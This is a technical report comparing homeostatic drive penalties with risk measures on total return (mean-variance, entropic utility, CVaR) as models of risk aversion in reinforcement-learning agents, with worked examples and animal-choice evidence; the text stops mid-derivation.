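# Per-step penalties on internal states and risk measures on total return: two kinds of caution in sequential agents

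## What is being compared, and what terms does the comparison need?

An agent that makes a sequence of decisions, such as a robot, a trading program, an investor or a foraging animal, is risk-averse if it tends to give up some average performance for more predictable results. Researchers model this tendency mathematically in two main ways. A per-step penalty on an internal state lowers the agent's score at every step according to how far a variable it must regulate, such as energy or temperature, is from a fixed set point. A risk measure on the total return evaluates the distribution of the agent's total reward over whole runs, using more than the average.

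A robot tries to keep its battery near half charge. The battery is at 40%, and the robot can use a reliable charger that adds exactly 10 points or a faulty one that adds either nothing or 20 points, with equal chances. Both chargers add 10 points on average, but the robot picks the reliable one because either outcome of the faulty one would leave it 10 points away from half charge. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives a general recipe for agents of this kind. Energy, thermal load or motor strain become internal variables, and a penalty for straying from their preferred range is subtracted from the agent's ordinary reward. A weight on the penalty sets how much regulation counts relative to the task.

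Suppose a trading program is designed to earn income while avoiding bad yearly totals. One strategy gains 50 every year. Another gains 120 in nine years out of ten and loses 500 in the tenth, for an average gain of 58. The program chooses the steady 50, accepting an average gain that is 8 lower to avoid the bad year. *Risk-averse policies for natural gas futures trading using distributional reinforcement learning* (2025) describes agents with this type of objective, which maximise a risk measure of their cumulative discounted reward.

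Both agents look cautious because each turns down a gamble that is, on average, at least as good as what it accepts. The literature uses "risk aversion" for both kinds of behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists it among the behaviours of agents that regulate an internal state, while *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) applies the term to controllers that minimise a risk measure of a total cost. But the battery agent cares about its charge at each moment, while the income agent cares about its total income for the year. Seeing how much this difference matters requires writing the two objectives in the same notation.

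### Markov decision processes

The common notation is that of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent acting step by step in a world that involves chance. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include everything from the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. Some problems require a wider class of policies that can depend on the whole history.

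*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, high charge and low charge. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. A search may reduce a high charge to low, or run the battery flat if the charge is already low. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the charge returns to high.

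Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's body. An internal state H, such as a battery's charge level or a body temperature, is therefore one component of the state s and not part of the agent.

The return is the total reward of one run:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35%. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The return G is random because the world, and sometimes the policy, is random, so the same policy gives different returns on different runs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected return E[G], which is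 the average of G over those runs.

### The Bellman equation and dynamic programming

Searching through all policies for the one with the highest expected return would be hopeless in any problem of size. What saves the situation is that the return has a simple recursive structure. The return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Write v(s) for the value of a state, meaning the highest expected return the agent can get from there. Then

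$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big]$$

where r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′. This is the Bellman equation. In words: a state is worth what the best action brings at once, plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads.

Dynamic programming solves such a problem backwards. The textbook leaves the can robot's numbers as letters, so suppose that a completed search brings 2 cans and waiting brings 1, that a search on high charge leaves it high half the time, that a search on low charge runs the battery flat half the time, and that γ is 0.9. With one step left, a robot on low charge gets 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and an average of −0.5 for searching, so it waits. On high charge it searches, for 2. With two steps left, the calculation needs only these two values,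 1 and 2, to account for the last step. Waiting on low charge is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and recharging 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot still waits. With three steps left, recharging is better, at 3.02 against 2.71, and it remains better for every longer horizon. Each stage of the calculation combines the results of a single step with stored values for the remaining steps, without evaluating a complete run.

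If the run never ends, the values settle at about 13.8 for high charge and 12.4 for low, and the best policy is to search on high and recharge on low. This robot maximises the plain average of its return and has no risk aversion, though a person watching would call it prudent. It recharges because the penalties for rescues lower its average return; without them, it would go on searching with a nearly empty battery. So prudent behaviour by itself is weak evidence about an agent's attitude to risk. A better test is which option the agent chooses when a safe one and a risky one have the same average return.

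### Occupancy

There is another way to look at a policy, which drops the order of events and asks only where the agent spends its time. The occupancy of a state and action is the expected discounted share of time the policy spends there. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\lambda(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

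The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Occupancy is useful because it turns an expected discounted sum over infinitely many steps into a simple average, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. For any function of what happens at a single step, the average under the occupancy equals 1 − γ times the expected discounted sum. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) writes out this identity for functions of a state, an action and the next state.

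We can check this on the can robot. If it starts with high charge and follows the best policy, it spends about 69% of its discounted time searching on high charge and 31% recharging on low charge. Searching earns a reward of 2 and recharging earns 0, so the average reward under the occupancy is 1.38, which is a tenth of the starting state's value of 13.8.

### Risk aversion for a single gamble

Every quantity so far has been an average. Risk aversion is easiest to define for a single decision in which time plays no part. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, offer a choice between a certain 50 and a 5% chance of 1,000. Both are worth 50 on average, and most people take the certain 50. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher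 average, 5.5, but it is still natural to prefer the 5.

Economists usually model such preferences with a utility function u, which converts amounts into how much they count for the agent. The agent then maximises the average of u(X), where X is the random amount, instead of the average of X. If u is a rising straight line, both give the same choices and the agent is risk-neutral. If u is concave, rising but flattening out, each further unit counts for less than the one before, so a gain adds less than a loss of the same size takes away.

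Jensen's inequality makes this exact. For any concave u,

$$E[u(X)] \le u(E[X])$$

so the average utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its average. The picture behind it is a straight line drawn between two points on the curve. A gamble between two outcomes sits somewhere on that line, and on a concave curve the line runs below the curve. For a convex u, which steepens as it rises, the inequality turns round and the agent seeks risk.

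An average utility has no units that mean anything, so it helps to convert it back into an amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble:

$$CE(X) = u^{-1}\big(E[u(X)]\big)$$

Let u be the square root. The even chance of 11 or nothing has an average utility of √11/2, about 1.66, which squares to a certainty equivalent of 2.75. An agent with this utility prefers the sure 5 to the gamble, and would prefer even a sure 3. The gap between the gamble's mean and its certainty equivalent, also 2.75 here, is the risk premium, the most expected value the agent would give up to avoid the risk.

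How much the agent gives up depends on how sharply u bends. If the square root is replaced by the power 0.9, which is nearly straight, the certainty equivalent rises to about 5.09, so the agent chooses the gamble over a sure 5. It is still risk-averse by the definition, since it would prefer a sure 5.5 to the gamble. The standard measure of the bend is −u″(x)/u′(x), the negative of the second derivative divided by the first. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary scale of u. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013; first published in 1964) relates a local measure of this kind to the premium an agent would pay to avoid a given risk.

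### Inside the sum and outside it

A single gamble has only one place to put the curve. A run of many steps has two. With D for the drive, a function that measures how far the internal state H is from its set point, and ρ for a risk measure, the two agents' objectives are:

- Battery agent: minimise $E\big[\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_t)\big]$
- Income agent: maximise $\rho(G) = \rho\big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\big)$

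The battery agent's model applies the curve inside the sum. At each step, it uses the curve to turn the charge's distance from the set point into a penalty, then discounts the penalties, adds them and averages over runs. The income agent's model first totals the unmodified rewards in each run, then applies the curve to the distribution of those totals across runs. The simplest choice of ρ is the certainty equivalent from the last section, with G in place of X. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) lists other common choices, including mean-variance, conditional value-at-risk and entropic risk. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states the general problem in the same form used here, as maximising some ρ of the return.

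The result can depend on whether a curve is applied to each reward before adding or to the total afterwards. With rewards of 4 and 9, no discounting and a square-root curve, applying the curve first gives 2 + 3 = 5, while adding first gives √13, about 3.6.

The battery agent has an ordinary MDP objective. D(H_t) depends only on the state at time t, so −D(H_t) can serve as the reward, and the Bellman equation applies unchanged. By the occupancy identity, the objective is also the average of D over the states where the agent spends its time, up to the factor 1 − γ. The income agent's objective depends on which visits occur in the same run, because G is a total within a run. Occupancy leaves this out, since it records only how much time the policy spends in each state, averaged over all runs.

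What an agent regulates doesn't determine which kind of objective it has. In one example, Smith and Chapman apply risk measures to the total cost of a thermostatic regulator, though temperature regulation seems suited to set points and drives. A designer can also combine both kinds of objective, with a curved penalty at each step and a risk measure applied to the sum.

### Rewards, costs and signs

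The battery agent minimises a cost and the income agent maximises a reward. This difference often causes confusion, because control engineers mostly work with costs and reinforcement learning researchers with rewards. Here G is always a total reward, C = −G is the corresponding total cost, and D is a cost.

A risk-averse agent has a concave utility function when it maximises reward and a convex cost function when it minimises cost, because a concave utility u for rewards corresponds to −u(−c) for a cost c, which is convex. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that an agent that minimises the expected value of a concave function of cost is risk-seeking. A risk-averse agent's certainty equivalent is below the mean for rewards but above it for costs. For example, suppose the cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability and the function is the square. The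 average of the squares is 50, whose root is about 7.1, so the agent would accept a certain cost of 7 to avoid a gamble that costs 5 on average.

| | Total reward G | Total cost C |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's aim | maximise | minimise |
| Risk-averse curve | concave | convex |
| Certainty equivalent, if risk-averse | at or below the mean | at or above the mean |

Papers also use different letters for the same quantities. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write β for the discount factor and γ for the strength of risk aversion. This report uses γ for the discount factor, β for the strength of risk aversion in the exponential utility of a reward, and θ for the corresponding strength for costs. Positive values of β and θ mean risk aversion. Smith and Chapman's θ has the opposite sign, so in their formulas a more negative θ means a more cautious controller.

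## How does a penalty on an internal state make an agent avoid gambles?

The battery robot's choice between chargers was an easy case because the reliable charger would take it exactly to its set point. A hungry animal choosing between a small certain meal and a chance of a large one will often still be hungry afterwards. In that case, its choice depends on how fast the penalty grows with distance from the set point.

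The best-known theory of such agents is homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from changes in the agent's internal state. It builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's proposal in the 1940s that food rewards a hungry animal because it reduces a need. Keramati and Gutkin put this idea into a form that a learning algorithm can use in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), then added simulations in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). Both papers list risk aversion among the behaviours that follow from the theory.

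### The drive function

Suppose the internal state H consists of N variables, such as blood glucose and body temperature, and each variable h_i has a set point h_i*. The drive is

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

So we raise each variable's distance from its set point to the power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If an outcome K, such as a meal, moves the state from H to H + K, the reward is the fall in drive:

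$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

With a single variable, the drive is the agent's distance from its set point raised to the power n/m. If n is larger than m, the drive is convex, so it gets steeper as the distance grows, whereas it flattens out if n is smaller than m.

Keramati and Gutkin assume n > m > 1 and derive four properties for an agent below its set point. A bigger meal gives more reward. The same meal gives more reward when the agent is hungrier, and less when it also has an unrelated need, such as thirst. Finally, reward is a concave function of meal size, which by Jensen's inequality makes the agent risk-averse. The assumption n > m guarantees the convexity that produces both the hunger effect and the risk aversion. The assumption m > 1 is needed for thirst to affect the value of food, because with m = 1 the needs would simply add up.

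In this section, n is the power inside the sum and m is the root outside it. The condition on them is printed differently across papers. The 2011 paper has the same formula but gives the condition as m > n > 2. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues gives m > n > 1 but also swaps the two letters in the formula, so its condition is equivalent to the 2014 one. The 2011 condition does differ, and it looks like a mistake. With one variable, it makes n/m less than 1, so the agent seeks gambles and values food less the hungrier it gets.

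### Why rewarding improvement penalises deviation

This reward pays the agent for changes in its drive, whereas the battery agent's objective charges for the drive itself at every step. With discounting, the two objectives favour the same policies. Writing D_t for D(H_t), the discounted sum of rewards over a run is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

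We can check this by collecting terms. D_0 appears once, with weight 1. Every later drive D_{t+1} appears twice, with weight −γ^t as the end of one step and +γ^{t+1} as the start of the next, for a total of −(1 − γ)γ^t. Since the agent can't change D_0 and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that collects the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, but the algebra works for any path as long as the drive stays bounded. Because the identity holds for every run, it also holds for averages over runs. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) prove a continuous-time version in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, with ln γ in place of −(1 − γ). The result depends on discounting, because at γ = 1 the rewards add up to the difference between the first and last drive,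 whatever happens in between.

If the two objectives have the same best policy, why not charge for the drive directly? One reason is that agents seem to learn better from improvement. Yoshida (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks do the learning, and the difference of drives performed best. The 2025 review connects this reward to reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward that guide learning without changing which policy is best. The connection is easy to see if we split the reward in two:

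$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}) - (1-\gamma) D_{t+1}$$

Over a whole run, the discounted sum of the bracketed terms is D_0 for every policy. The remaining term is an ordinary per-step penalty.

### The same gamble under three drives

Suppose an agent has one internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0 and a current level of −4. It can choose a meal that adds 2 for certain, or toss a fair coin for a meal that adds either 4 or nothing. Both options add 2 on average. If its energy then stays where the meal leaves it, the discounted sum of rewards equals the reward for this step, so we only need to compare that reward.

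| Drive | Reward for a certain +2 | Average reward for the coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 12 | 8 | certain meal |
| Plain distance | 2 | 2 | indifferent |
| Square root of distance | 0.59 | 1 | coin toss |

With the squared drive, the first 2 units of energy lower the drive from 16 to 4, and the next 2 lower it only from 4 to 0. Tossing the coin risks the first 2 units for a chance at the next 2, which reduce the drive less, so the agent avoids the gamble. With the square-root drive, the first 2 units lower the drive by 0.59 and the next 2 lower it by 1.41, so the agent gambles. A penalty for being away from a set point is therefore not enough to make an agent risk-averse.

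The same numbers show why the hunger effect and the risk aversion go together. If the first units are worth more than the later ones, a meal is worth more to an agent that starts further from the set point, and that agent also loses more by missing it. With a single internal variable, no drive function can make hungry animals both value food more and like gambles that stay below the set point. Evidence about how hard animals work for food when hungry is therefore also indirect evidence about the risk claim.

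Some earlier models set the reward to the level of deprivation times the amount of food. They capture the hunger effect, but the reward rises linearly with the amount, so the agent is indifferent between a certain meal and a gamble with the same mean. Keramati and Gutkin show that such a model is a linear approximation to theirs. The approximation omits the curvature that makes their agent risk-averse.

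### Overshoot, other needs and recovery

A large meal can carry the agent past its set point. With the squared drive and a starting level of −4, the reward is 16 for a meal of 4, 12 for a meal of 6, 0 for a meal of 8, and −20 for a meal of 10. Keramati and Gutkin propose this rise and fall as an experimental test, since reward doesn't fall with larger meals in the straight-line models.

The risk of overshooting its set point also makes the agent avoid some gambles, whatever the curvature of its drive. If the same agent is offered either a certain meal of 4 units or a coin toss between 0 and 8, the certain meal takes it exactly to its set point, while either result of the toss leaves it 4 units away. All three agents in the table would therefore take the certain meal, including the one with the square-root drive. The battery robot faced the same kind of choice, so its choice of charger was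 not evidence that its drive was convex.

A second need can also create risk aversion. If the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with n = m = 2, an agent that lacks only energy is indifferent between the certain 2 and the coin toss, as in the middle row of the table. If the agent is also 3 units short of water, its drive starts at 5. The certain meal lowers the drive to about 3.61, a reward of 1.39. The coin toss leaves it at 5 or lowers it to 3, for an average reward of 1. The agent now prefers the certain meal because food alone can't bring its drive below 3, and the last units of energy lower it only slightly. On this model, an animal that is both hungry and thirsty should be more careful about food than one that is only hungry.

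The same drive can also produce strong or weak risk aversion depending on how easily the agent can recover from a bad result. In the coin toss with the squared drive, the certain meal has an advantage of 4 if the loser stays at −4 permanently. If every agent can instead fill up to its set point on the next step, the identity above gives a return of 15.6 for the certain meal and 15.2 for the coin toss at γ = 0.9, so the advantage shrinks to 0.4.

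### How much food will the agent give up for certainty?

The risk premium from the previous section puts a number on this. Suppose the average outcome of a gamble would take the agent to a level h below its set point, and the gamble adds a random amount with mean zero and variance σ² around that level. The premium π, measured in units of energy, satisfies

$$D(h - \pi) = E[D(h + \varepsilon)]$$

where ε is the random part. For a small gamble, the left side is roughly D(h) + π|D′(h)|, because the drive rises as energy falls. The right side is roughly D(h) + ½σ²D″(h), since the mean of ε is zero. Setting them equal gives

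$$\pi \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{D''(h)}{|D'(h)|}$$

The ratio is the standard measure of risk aversion for the utility u = −D. For the squared drive it equals one over the distance from the set point, so the premium shrinks as the agent gets hungrier. Here is the coin toss between 0 and 4 again, from three starting levels and with exact premiums:

| Starting energy | Reward for a certain +2 | Average reward for the coin toss | Risk premium |
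|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12 | 8 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 36 | 32 | 0.25 |
| −20 | 76 | 72 | 0.11 |

(The approximation gives 1.00, 0.25 and 0.11.) The certain meal always gives 4 more reward than the gamble on average. But each unit of energy is worth more to a hungrier agent, so it takes fewer units to make up the difference.

Any drive of Keramati and Gutkin's form with a single variable and n > m behaves this way, because the ratio is then (n/m − 1) divided by the distance. Other convex penalties behave differently. If the drive grew exponentially with distance, the premium would be the same at every level of hunger, and with a still steeper drive the premium could increase with hunger. The prediction that hungry agents give up less food for certainty therefore depends on the choice of a power function and doesn't follow from regulating an internal state alone.

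### The 2014 simulations

Keramati and Gutkin simulated this risk avoidance with an agent that can stay in its compartment or cross to another on every trial. The safe compartment always supplies 2 units of energy. The risky one supplies 8 units a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Both average 2 units per trial, the same amount the agent uses, and the agent starts at its set point. It learns to prefer the safe compartment. Keramati and Gutkin explain that frequent small deviations from the set point are better than rare drastic ones, and suggest that an animal has good reason to avoid drastic deviations because they might kill it.

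The result is correct, but this design can't show that the convexity of the drive matters. An agent that starts at its set point and stays in the safe compartment takes in exactly what it uses, so its drive is zero on every trial, and no policy can do better, whatever the shape of the drive. An agent with the square-root drive, which gambles when hungry, should settle in the safe compartment too. To test the condition n > m, the simulation would have to keep the agent far enough below its set point that neither option can overshoot it.

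Keramati and Gutkin also simulated whether an agent that starts out knowing nothing would avoid extreme states. An animal can't learn that a body temperature above 45°C is deadly by trying it. The simulated agent has one internal variable with a set point of 0. The variable starts at 30, and on each trial the agent raises or lowers it by one unit. At first the agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in a row in one direction. The chance of taking three in a given direction is one in eight. When the agent turns back and later returns to a state it has visited, it has already been punished for moving outwards from there, so it is less likely to do so again. Over time it drifts towards the set point.

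In 10⁶ trials, this agent never went more than 40 units from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin also ran 10⁵ agents for 1,500 trials each, again starting from 30. The average state converged to the set point, the spread stabilized, and the largest deviation was 61. They report that the agents also stayed within bounds with different starting states, exploration rates, discount factors or exponents.

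These figures are the largest deviations observed, and the learning rule doesn't guarantee a limit. The 10⁵ agents had 150 times as many trials between them as the single agent, and one of them deviated considerably further. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died. Staying within bounds is also a different kind of caution from risk aversion. Each action in this simulation always changes the state by one unit, so the agent never faces a gamble. It stays within bounds even with m = n = 1, where the drive is simply the distance from the set point and an agent below its set point is risk-neutral.

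Simulations like these can show that a simple learning algorithm finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that the equations imply. This matters because a proof that a policy is best doesn't show that an animal could learn it. But the modellers choose the drive function themselves, so we can't use a simulation to determine whether real animals have a drive function of that shape.

### What later versions add

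Later work has mostly made the bodies and environments more realistic. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues objected that an agent in the original theory could reach its set point once and then do nothing. In their model the body changes continuously, so the agent has to keep finding resources. They list risk avoidance among the model's properties, but they leave out randomness and use the Euclidean distance as the drive. As the food and water example showed, that drive produces no risk aversion below the set point unless a second need is also unmet. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, trained an agent that learned to hold two resources near their set points while managing fatigue, also without randomness.

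*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) goes further in comparing agents with animals. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk around collecting two kinds of food, with the squared distance from its nutritional set point as the drive. When an animal's only food has the wrong mix of nutrients, it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other, and biologists have described several typical compromises. The robots reproduced three of these when the researchers changed how the robots' bodies processed nutrients, without changing the reward function. This is good evidence that the theory scales up to continuous motor control and can produce lifelike feeding. It doesn't show how the drive affects risk-taking, because the robots never chose between a certain meal and an uncertain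 one. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same kind of reward to study how agents might come to help each other.

The 2025 review presents risk aversion as a consequence of the drive's shape and adds loss aversion, meaning that losses count for more than equal gains. Loss aversion also follows from convexity. With the squared drive and a level of −4, gaining 1 unit lowers the drive by 7 and losing 1 raises it by 9. Yoshida and colleagues call this compatible with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. The agent only partly matches that theory, in which people typically avoid gambles over gains but take gambles to escape a loss. The agent with the squared drive avoids both kinds of gamble. A certain loss of 2 raises its drive by 20, while a coin toss between losing 4 and losing nothing raises it by 24 on average. Keramati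 and Gutkin listed this asymmetry in 2014 as something their drive function couldn't yet explain.

### Do animals behave this way?

The original papers give animal evidence for the first three properties of the drive. Rats, for example, press a lever more times for a larger meal or when they are hungrier. For risk aversion, the 2014 paper relies on the textbook link to concave utility, and none of the five predictions it lists is about gambles. Other researchers have measured animals' choices under risk, with mixed results.

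Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, gave mice two levers with the same overall payoff. One gave a small certain reward and the other a larger uncertain one. Mice with free access to food chose the two levers equally often, however risky the second was. After going without food or water, mice working for sugar solution preferred the certain lever. This fits the claim that deprived animals avoid gambles, but seems to contradict the prediction that risk aversion shrinks as hunger grows.

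There may be no real clash, because the experiment measured how often the mice chose each lever, while the risk premium measures how much food they would give up to avoid the gamble. If an animal's choices are noisy and depend on the difference in reward between the options, the relevant quantity is ½σ²D″, without the division by |D′|. This quantity is the constant 4 in the table of starting levels. It grows with deprivation, as the mice's preference did, if the drive is steeper than a square, but it shrinks for the power of 4/3 that Keramati and Gutkin used in their random-walk simulation. The mice's choices therefore fit some convex drives better than others, though well-fed mice may simply not have cared much about sugar.

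*Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) reports that rhesus macaques, unlike most other animals, strongly prefer risky rewards to safe ones of similar average value. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of animal gambling experiments, describes one in which macaques looked at one of two targets to get juice. They preferred the risky target regardless of their internal state, and kept choosing it even when it gave less juice on average. A convex drive cannot produce that preference in an animal that knows the odds.

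Heilbronner and Hayden suspect the design of the experiments, in which the stakes are very small and the gambles follow one another quickly. Homeostatic theory gives this explanation some support. Risk premiums shrink with the square of the stake. The agent at −4 with the squared drive would give up about 41% of the average meal to avoid a coin toss between 0 and 4, but only about 0.25% to avoid one between 0 and 0.04. Other influences could easily outweigh an effect that weak. A bad result also doesn't last when the next gamble comes seconds later.

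But Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, raised the stakes with bigger rewards, food instead of juice, fewer trials and gambles that could yield nothing. Their monkeys still preferred the risky option unless the safe one was better on average. One explanation they consider is that the monkeys go by the largest possible reward, in which case their choices are weak evidence about any drive.

Hunger and thirst seem to affect monkeys' attitudes to risk in some experiments. In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys*, two monkeys became more inclined to gamble as they accumulated rewards during a session, and a third became less risk-averse. Like the mice, the monkeys were more cautious when their need was greater. A steep convex drive could explain the third monkey's behavior, but not that of the two that liked gambles.

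A direct test would first estimate the drive curve from behaviour that involves no risk, such as how hard an animal works for meals of different sizes at different levels of hunger. That curve should then predict which gambles the animal turns down and how much food it gives up to avoid them. The theory derives both the hunger effect and the risk aversion from the curve's convexity, so an animal that reliably showed only one of them would be evidence against the theory.

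## How do criteria on the total return measure risk?

A criterion on the total return G turns the distribution of G into a single score and, unlike a drive, needs no set point. Two policies with the same distribution of G therefore get the same score, even if one earns steadily and the other earns everything on the last day.

Suppose one policy always gives a total return of 10, while another gives 0 or 25 with equal probability. The second policy averages 12.5, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it. A cautious agent might reject it because the total varies too much, because low totals weigh more heavily than high ones, or because half the runs return 0. Mean-variance, exponential utility and CVaR formalize these three reasons, respectively.

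### Mean-variance

The simplest criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$MV(G) = E[G] - w\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The mean-variance criterion, which subtracts w times the variance of the return from its mean, comes from finance. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should maximise expected returns alone, and studied the rule that they should want a high expected return and a low variance. The weight w is the amount of average return the agent will give up to remove one unit of variance. Both results of the coin flip are 12.5 away from the mean of 12.5, so the variance is 12.5², or 156.25. With w = 0.05, the penalty is 7.8 and the gamble scores 4.7, below the sure 10. The agent would accept the coin flip only if w were below 0.016.

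For an agent that acts over many steps, the variance has to cover the whole run. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gives a formula for the variance V(s) of the return from state s under a fixed policy. With v for the policy's expected return and s′ for the next state,

$$V(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma v(s')\big) + \gamma^2 E[V(s')]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that the next step will resolve, and the second is the uncertainty that will remain after it. The discount factor is squared because halving a random amount divides its variance by four.

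In Sobel's numerical example, γ is 0.5 and the agent can collect a guaranteed return of 3. It can instead wait without reward, with a 20% chance at each step of moving to a state worth 20. Waiting has an average return of 3.33 and a variance of 13.9, so a mean-variance agent waits only if w is below 0.024. Sobel also discussed subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and warned that the usual algorithm for improving a policy may fail with such a criterion.

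### Exponential utility

The second criterion is the certainty equivalent from the first section, with the utility function u(G) = −exp(−βG):

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big]$$

Howard and Matheson introduced the entropic criterion to Markov decision processes in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). The exponential gives low totals more weight, and β sets how much more. With β = 0.1, a total of 0 becomes exp(0) = 1 and a total of 25 becomes exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.082. Their average is 0.541, which converts back to an entropic value of −ln(0.541)/0.1 ≈ 6.1, so the agent again prefers the sure 10. As β approaches 0, the entropic value approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible total.

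For this utility, the standard measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals β at every level of return. Adding a guaranteed 1,000 to both options therefore does not change the choice, just as an exponentially growing drive gives the same risk premium at every level of hunger.

Whether a value of β is large depends on the stakes. Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, compare a sure $4.5 million with an even chance of $10 million or nothing. Their utility function corresponds to a β of about 0.0000003 per dollar. Even a β this small makes the gamble worth only about $2.1 million to the agent. The effect depends on β times the spread of the totals, which is 3 here. If a programmer switches the rewards from dollars to cents, the programmer must also divide β by 100 to describe the same agent.

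### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α fraction of totals. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the coin flip's totals are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

CVaR developed out of value-at-risk, the threshold that marks off the worst α fraction of totals. This threshold alone can mislead. The trading program's risky strategy gains 120 in nine years out of ten and loses 500 in the tenth. The worst 20% of years include the loss of 500, but the threshold is 120, so an agent that maximised value-at-risk would choose the risky strategy over a steady 50. CVaR at 20% is the average of −500 and 120, which is −190, so an agent that maximised CVaR would choose the steady 50.

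Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, presented a technique that calculates the value-at-risk while optimising CVaR. For returns, the formula behind it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_s \Big\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(s-G,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

The variable s is a trial threshold. The formula subtracts the average shortfall below s, divided by α, and the best s is the value-at-risk.

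When the totals can take only a few values, "the average of the worst 80%" must be defined carefully. For the coin flip, it means all of the 50% chance of 0 and 30 percentage points of the 50% chance of 25, which gives 9.4. Averaging every total at or below the threshold would include both outcomes in full and give 12.5. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR) that most definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has jumps. With the formula above, the agent accepts the coin flip only if α is more than five sixths.

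Unlike β and w, α has no units, and this changes how the agent treats small gambles. If we divide all the stakes by ten, the choice is between a sure 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2.5. With the same settings as before, the coin flip is worth 1.17 under both mean-variance and the entropic value, so an agent using either one now takes it. Under CVaR at 50%, it is still worth 0. Criteria based on smooth utility functions become risk-neutral as the stakes shrink to nothing, but CVaR corresponds to a utility function with a kink, so a CVaR agent is equally cautious at any scale. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that a broad family of criteria, including CVaR, becomes risk-neutral in this limit, which is therefore incorrect for CVaR.

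### The entropic value as mean and variance

Mean-variance and the entropic value gave the same answer for the small coin flip because, for small β, they are nearly the same criterion. To see this, expand the exponential inside the average:

$$E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big] \approx 1 - \beta E[G] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}E[G^2]$$

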